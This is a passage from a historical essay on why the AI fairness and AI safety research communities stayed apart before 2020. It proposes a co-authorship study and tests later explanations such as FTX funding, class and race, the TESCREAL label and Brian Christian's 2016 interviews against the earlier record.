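*AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) covers literature from 1985 to 2019, which is the relevant period, but it treats fairness as part of technical AI safety. Its counts therefore combine the two communities and can't be used to compare them. Another project mapped the co-authors of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, but it included no fairness papers, so it can't show how far apart the two communities were in co-authorship.

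Data from 2020 onwards cannot show why the communities were separate in 2016. A gap between co-authors in 2023 might have existed since 2014, or might have opened in 2021 after people quarrelled. The people also differ, because a third of Roytburg and Miller's papers come from language processing conferences, where neither the fairness nor the safety community had taken shape. Roytburg and Miller say that their study excludes the work that formed both fields.

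### A study that could

Most of the material for a better study already exists. Researchers could identify the fairness community from the programmes and committee lists of FAT/ML and FAT*. They could identify much of the safety community from Riedel and Deibel's database, which anyone may reuse, though its coverage before 2016 is patchy.

Riedel and Deibel's list of papers would need some correction, because they included a paper only if concern about transformative AI had motivated it, and motives are hard to judge. One researcher objected in the comments that they listed DeepMind's papers on robustness but left out nearly identical work from elsewhere. Riedel agreed that the criteria could favour known safety organisations.

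Whoever did the study should label researchers before counting joint papers. They could label researchers active in 2014 and 2015 by their work in those two years, then count joint papers from 2016 to 2019, so that no joint paper could change the label of anyone who wrote it. The count should include papers on any subject, since a fairness researcher and a safety researcher might well have worked together on something else, as Hardt and Goodfellow did on saliency maps.

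Suppose the lists contained 200 fairness researchers and 100 safety researchers. There would be 24,850 possible pairs within the communities and 20,000 across them. If 500 of the pairs within the communities had written together, about 2%, the same rate would give roughly 400 pairs across them. If only ten pairs across them had written together, the shortfall would be clear without sophisticated statistics.

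Researchers who share a subject will always write together more than those who don't, so it is more useful to compare how often fairness researchers wrote with safety researchers and how often they wrote with lawyers and sociologists. If they wrote with safety researchers far less often, different training could not be the whole explanation, because lawyers and sociologists also have different training.

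To test separately whether publication habits kept the communities apart, researchers would need to compare safety researchers who published at NIPS or ICML with those who wrote almost entirely for forums and institutes. If habits mattered, the first group should have had noticeably more fairness co-authors, even among people at the same university. Someone would also have to go through reference lists by hand, because citation databases miss most blog posts.

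The largest gap in a count of papers is the joint projects that researchers discussed and then dropped. Interviews would have to fill it, because those researchers are the most likely to know what stopped them.

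## Explanations given after 2020, checked against the earlier record

Most people who have tried to explain the separation did so after 2020, when the two communities had begun to quarrel in public. Someone looking back from 2023 may remember 2016 accurately or may project the 2023 quarrel onto it. To tell which, we need to know what happened between those years and when.

### What happened between 2020 and 2023

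Gebru's exit from Google in December 2020 came first. She co-led the company's Ethical AI group and had written a paper with six colleagues about the dangers of large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) gives both sides' accounts. Google told the employees who had worked on the paper to take their names off it. Gebru replied that she would if the company revealed who had criticised the paper and made its reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she said, she would consider resigning. She also emailed women colleagues, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices". The next day she learned she no longer had a job. Gebru says Google fired her, but Google says she resigned.

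Timnit Gebru's dispute was with Google, and neither side's account of it involves a safety researcher. The connection to AI safety came in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, a former Google colleague who had started to warn about advanced AI, explained on CNN why he had not spoken up for her. He said her ideas "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines taking over. He told the magazine that he had stayed out of the dispute because colleagues he trusted disagreed about what had happened.

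The FTX Future Fund opened early in 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and closed that November when the exchange went bankrupt. That month, Aaronson said in his talk in Texas that the two communities "despise each other" and compared them to the rival Judean fronts in a Monty Python film. Häggström thinks the joke exaggerates, though less than he would like. The headline on Piper's article had already described the two sides as "deeply divided" in August 2022.

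The best-known clashes followed in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) reports that the letter drew over 30,000 signatures and an angry response from researchers who thought it focused on speculative risks and ignored harm the industry was already causing. In May more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

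Journalists soon began writing about AI factions. On 31 March 2023, Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* divided the technology industry into factions. By September, Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* described "battles among deeply divided factions" beneath almost every public statement about AI.

### Rivalry for attention

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, thinks the main source of conflict is competition for attention and resources, whether real or only perceived. He found that demands for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the fairness side, and that safety researchers mostly complained about them. He had expected such demands from both sides. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh likewise found confrontation more often in ethics papers than in safety papers, although it was rare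 in both.

Whether one subject crowds out the other depends on whether total attention is fixed. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a year about harm from AI, 90 on present harms such as bias and 10 on extinction. If articles on extinction rise to 40 and the total stays at 100, coverage of present harms falls by a third, to 60 articles. But if alarm about extinction gets editors interested in AI and the total doubles to 200, with 40 still on extinction, coverage of present harms rises to 160.

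Häggström cites two early studies of whether attention to AI safety helps or hurts work on AI ethics. Grunewald looked at various measures of attention and resources after the open letters of 2023 and found that AI ethics had gained substantially by the end of the year. In an experiment, Friedrich found that people became more supportive of work on ethical problems after reading about safety concerns. Neither study is conclusive, and much else was happening in AI in 2023.

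People did complain about this rivalry before 2020. Crawford called fear of superintelligence a distraction in June 2016, and by 2018 Krakovna was hearing the charge often. The later studies can't settle whether Crawford or Krakovna was right about those years, because ChatGPT had made AI front-page news by the time anyone measured the effect. Competition for press coverage is also a poor explanation for the shortage of joint papers. Researchers who compete for a journalist's attention can still write together, and a joint project might have won coverage for both.

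### Money from FTX

In a 2023 conversation with Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who had once belonged to the longtermist movement, Gebru said that effective altruists were now "at the forefront of all of the funding" (Truthdig, *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*). She said they had given the AI company Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars, and she felt they were preventing her from doing her job. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) also counts financial interests among the causes of the divide, but calls it "simplistic" to think they are the only cause.

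One could argue that the two communities stayed separate before 2020 because safety researchers had a billionaire's backing and so did not need fairness researchers or their funders.

This explanation fails on timing. The Future Fund opened more than seven years after the first FAT/ML workshop. Bankman-Fried founded FTX in 2019, the last year of the period, and Anthropic did not exist until 2021. Nobody could have mentioned the fund in 2016, so the lack of testimony from then is not evidence either way. The fund did favour safety over fairness, but the communities were already separate before FTX's money arrived, so that money can't have caused the separation.

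Musk and Moskovitz paid for safety research from 2015, so a defender might answer that FTX is just the most notorious example of an older pattern. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary of Gebru and Torres's paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*, reports that their claim about billionaire funding names both men and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as well as Bankman-Fried. But this list groups the donors of 2015 with the donor of 2022 as if they had all been funding the field from the start. Bristow and colleagues list unequal resources among the fairness side's complaints, and note that some on the safety side dispute this complaint. It may be fair about 2022, but it does not describe 2017, since the grant records up to 2019 do not show that safety research was much better funded than fairness research.

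Gebru's memories count against the money explanation too. She says she first heard of effective altruism more than ten years before the conversation, and disliked it at once because it seemed abstract and remote from the people around her. Later an acquaintance came back from one of the movement's conferences and told her that the investor Peter Thiel had urged people to work on AI to save the world. The acquaintance explained that even a tiny chance of extinction mattered more than anything else, because so many people might live in the future. Gebru thought this was ridiculous. But she says people with such ideas were on the fringe of AI then, many in the field laughed at them, and "you could avoid them".

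By Gebru's account, the money forced her to deal with people she had been avoiding for years, rather than keeping them apart. Her story is one of the few first-hand reports of someone deliberately keeping away. It is limited as evidence because she was not working on fairness when she first heard of effective altruism, and she gave the account ten years later, during a public fight.

### Class and race

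Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's ethics team until Musk bought the company in 2022, attributed the fear of extinction to the social position of the people who hold it. She told Rolling Stone India that people who worry about extinction "look a particular way" and have a particular level of income. In her view, anyone rich enough, white enough or male enough to escape structural inequality will see other problems as the world's biggest.

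Unlike the explanation based on FTX's money, Chowdhury's appears clearly in the record from the period. Matthews had worried about white men in technology in 2015, Crawford had written about "affluent white men" and their fear of an apex predator seven years before Chowdhury, and O'Neil had grouped futurists by sex and race in 2017. Chowdhury therefore did not invent this motive after the disputes of the 2020s.

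But the people she was describing had changed. Crawford had meant mainly Musk and Bostrom. By August 2023, the people warning of extinction included Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2016, many of the industry's engineers had thought such warnings silly. So even an accurate count of who signed the extinction statement would be poor evidence of who worked on safety in 2016.

The explanation accounts less well for the separation itself. The timing is possible, since people's class and race predate both communities, but nobody knows how much the two communities differed in these respects. Bristow and colleagues say only that differences in values "may, in fact, be driven to some extent" by background and privilege.

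The larger difficulty is that Crawford and Chowdhury were explaining what people fear. To explain the lack of joint papers between the two communities, someone would have to show that a researcher's background also affected whom she was willing to write with. The texts from 2015 to 2017 contain no such case.

Häggström offers a matching explanation from the other side. He suggests that many fairness researchers see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and find it hard to make sense of a danger that would kill everybody equally. They may then relieve their discomfort by accepting weak arguments that the danger isn't real. He labels this explanation speculation, and gives it only after arguing at length that existential risk from AI is real.

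Versions of this idea also appeared earlier. Alexander accused O'Neil of signalling her class loyalties in 2017, and Krakovna remarked in 2018 that people who cared about social justice tended to choose algorithmic bias. Häggström's own examples are much more recent. In one, from July 2023, the safety researcher Andrew Critch recalled that a small percentage of AI professionals thought the world would be fairer if AI killed everyone. As Häggström reports it, this recollection concerns AI professionals in general, so it is weak evidence about the fairness community in 2023 and no evidence about it in 2016.

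### Labels that came later

Gebru and Torres's own explanation of the race to build human-level AI centres on an acronym. According to DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from the research institute that Gebru founded, the two coined the term in 2023. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In the conversation Torres described the less familiar ones roughly like this:

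- Extropianism: the first organised transhumanist movement, from the early 1990s.
- Singularitarianism: a version of transhumanism that stresses the intelligence explosion.
- Cosmism: transhumanism extended to colonising space and re-engineering the universe.
- Rationalism: learning to reason better, so that clever people can bring such a future about.
- Longtermism: giving moral priority to the far future.

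In an April 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, Gebru and Torres argue that these movements form a single bundle, that the bundle drives much of the effort to build human-level AI, and that it descends from eugenics by way of transhumanism.

Most of the seven ideologies are old enough that they could have contributed to the separation. Torres dates modern transhumanism to the late 1980s and early 1990s, and the word "longtermism" to 2017. Baum described the safety community's transhumanist roots before the quarrels began, so later critics did not invent that part of the argument. However, Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the culture of AI safety to cybernetics as well as transhumanism, and cybernetics is not one of the seven.

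The TESCREAL bundle is harder to date than its parts, because nobody had grouped them under that name until 2023. Torres notes in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023) that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter for a while. Andreessen wants AI to develop faster and thinks safety worries are the real danger. If the label fits both him and the people he opposes, it does not identify the safety community well. Brennan asks in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* whether the label is informative at all. Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of "grievance archaeology". He also says they quoted Hinton's view that superintelligence is a worse threat than bias but left out the end of the sentence, where Hinton called for urgent action on bias.

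The Truthdig transcript gives a good reason to doubt that this ideology kept fairness researchers away. Gebru says she did not know what cosmism was until she began reading for the paper, and that the direct link to eugenics surprised her. Torres, who had spent years in the longtermist community, was also surprised by what they found. If a leading critic and a former member both discovered the connection so late, few people can have been acting on it in 2016. The ideology could still have influenced what safety researchers chose to study, since people can absorb an outlook without knowing its history.

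One way to check a later label is to replace it with words people used at the time. The word "longtermist" did not yet exist in 2015, but we can accurately restate "Longtermists ignored discrimination in 2015" as "People worried about existential risk left discrimination out of their 2015 research agenda." "TESCREAL ideology divided the field in 2015" is much harder to restate, because no group at the time went by all seven names in the acronym.

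Hindsight can also make the time-horizon explanation look absurd, although in 2016 the two communities did expect their problems to arrive at very different dates. Häggström wants to drop the terms "near-term" and "long-term" because many experts now expect the decisive advances in AI within years. But he adds that as late as 2020 and 2021 people usually expected the wait to last decades, and that the most respected estimate of 2020 had a median of about thirty years.

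### Training, habits and lack of contact

Some later accounts put less weight on motives. Bristow and colleagues mainly want to show that the two hostile camps of public debate are stereotypes and that most people's views are more mixed, but they still see real differences. Safety researchers consider it much more likely than fairness researchers do that an AI system will escape human control. Safety researchers tend to add up everybody's interests, including those of future people, while fairness researchers give priority to the people who are worst off. The two groups also come from different disciplines.

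Bristow and colleagues add that the communities have often "not substantively interacted", which can lead them to talk past each other and raises the risk of animosity. On this account, the separation helps produce the hostility. This fits the dates far better than the idea that hostility caused the separation, since most of the public anger came after 2020.

However, Bristow and colleagues argue mainly about opinions, and researchers who agree about nearly everything may still work separately and never meet. Some of the differences that Bristow and colleagues list would make this more likely, because people from different disciplines read different journals and apply for different jobs.

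Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how the AI safety community holds together. A talk notice from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, describes the community's members as spread across industry, universities and policy organisations. The group's 2024 paper examined online forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. Several of these existed before 2020, including the forum LessWrong and Karnofsky's forecasts, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had a podcast by 2018. The prizes would need to be dated individually.

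A newcomer who got her reading, her career advice and her first audience from the same few hundred people would have had little reason to look elsewhere. This could plausibly have kept the two communities separate even without any dislike between them. But Ahmed and her colleagues studied only one community. Fairness researchers had their own mailing lists, institutes and conference, and we would need a similar study of them to know whether either group was harder to enter.

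The most recent testimony comes from Bo and colleagues, who surveyed 93 researchers in 2026 and interviewed 17 of them. Their main subject was why so few people who study AI risks do research with human subjects, not the earlier separation between the two communities. They found that technical researchers collaborate across disciplines less than those in governance or the social sciences. One interviewee said that people in different fields had "the same" mental structure but different methods, and found it hard to connect those who wanted to work on human-centred AI with those who already did.

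Hardly any of these people can describe the field in 2016 from experience. The survey's respondents had worked in it for 4.4 years on average, so a typical one arrived in about 2022. Of the 17 interviewees, four had at least seven years' experience, and only one had ten or more. That person mentioned money, saying that "the safety groups have money and presence", but was referring to a conference held in 2026.

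The interviews are more useful for identifying a mechanism that could also have operated earlier. Several younger researchers said that supervisors had discouraged them from research with people. One doctoral student planned to "shoehorn in" the questions they cared about while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Supervisors had just as much influence over students ten years earlier. These accounts are consistent with Milli's case at Berkeley and with what Dean and colleagues suggest, that newcomers learned from their supervisors what belonged to their field.

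### What Brian Christian heard in 2016

Brian Christian, an American writer on computer science, may be the best later witness. He began full-time work on a book about AI in the summer and autumn of 2016 and talked to researchers in both communities. He recalled in an interview, *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris 2021), that he had seen the two communities "really colliding" in 2016. He suspected that they were working on the same project, since a formula with six parameters that recommends parole and a language model with 100 billion parameters both have to do what people actually want.

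About half the researchers he tried this idea on agreed, and half disagreed. "It was pretty polarising, I would say," he told Wiblin. Amodei agreed early on and thought people underestimated how closely the technical problems were related.

Christian was recalling this four or five years later, and he had reasons to remember it this way. He had built his book on the idea that the two projects were one, and he was affiliated with Russell's center. He also did not say whether the people who disagreed came mostly from fairness, mostly from safety, or equally from both. But his memory of Amodei matches what Amodei and his co-authors wrote about fairness in 2016. The book came out in October 2020, two months before Gebru left Google.

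If Christian remembers correctly, researchers in 2016 disagreed about whether they shared a subject, and half of the people he asked already thought the two problems belonged together. This explanation is closer to what people wrote at the time than explanations based on class hatred or billionaires. A researcher who thinks two problems are unrelated can ignore the people working on the other one without disliking them.

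The reception of Christian's *The Alignment Problem* suggests that hostility was not universal in 2020 either. The book's publicity page carries praise from the cosmologist Martin Rees, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and from O'Neil, who had been rude about futurists three years earlier. O'Neil praised the book's account of the fairness community, including that community's "limitations". Publicity quotes are weak evidence, but it's hard to imagine the same pair of endorsements in the summer of 2023.

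By 2024, Häggström had been interested in AI's effects on society for ten to fifteen years and had hoped to work on both ethics and safety, yet he says the distinction between them did not become clear to him until recently. Aaronson thought the two terms were nearly synonyms until 2022. A feud that everyone in the field knew about would probably have reached both men, though they could easily have missed a less widely known quarrel, since neither was at the centre of either community before 2020.

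### Older feelings or newer ones?

A serious objection to dismissing later explanations as projection is that people may have had these feelings all along and kept quiet. A junior researcher at Google had little to gain in 2016 from saying that she distrusted her colleagues, and Gebru's exit suggests that speaking out could be risky. A public quarrel gives people a reason to speak and an audience. Gebru's dislike of effective altruism is the obvious example. If she remembers it correctly, it predates FAT/ML, and she had no need to discuss it until the movement's money reached her field.

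Silence in print is therefore weak evidence, and a little arithmetic shows how weak. Suppose 40 researchers privately disliked the other community in 2016, and each had a one in twenty chance of ever saying so in print. The chance that none of them did would be:

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13%

Finding no published complaints would be unsurprising even if dozens of researchers had them. Private messages would be a much better test. If each researcher with a complaint had an even chance of emailing a friend about it, a historian who read the emails of ten of these researchers would have about a one in a thousand chance of finding no complaints.

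But the objection can't excuse every later account, because then anyone could date a 2023 grievance to 2016 without evidence. Whittaker, for example, attended the Future of Life Institute's conference at Asilomar in January 2017. Häggström reports that in 2023 she dismissed existential risk from AI as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Someone who knew only that remark would probably guess that she had always kept well away from safety researchers. She may already have held that view in 2017, but it did not stop her from attending.

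Researchers could also use attendance to test other people's memories. If people who now say they disliked the other side early on really did, they should have attended fewer of its meetings before 2020 than colleagues in the same field and city who report no early dislike. If the dislike came later, the two groups should have attended about equally often. The guest lists for Puerto Rico and Asilomar already exist, but a fair comparison would also need the names of people who declined invitations.

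A conference programme could also show when Thiel gave the speech that Gebru heard about. Referees' reports, rejected grant applications and old emails could show whether anyone gave politics or dislike as a reason for refusing to work together. If Christian kept his notes, they should record what dozens of researchers in both communities said about each other between 2016 and 2020, before most of them had quarrelled.
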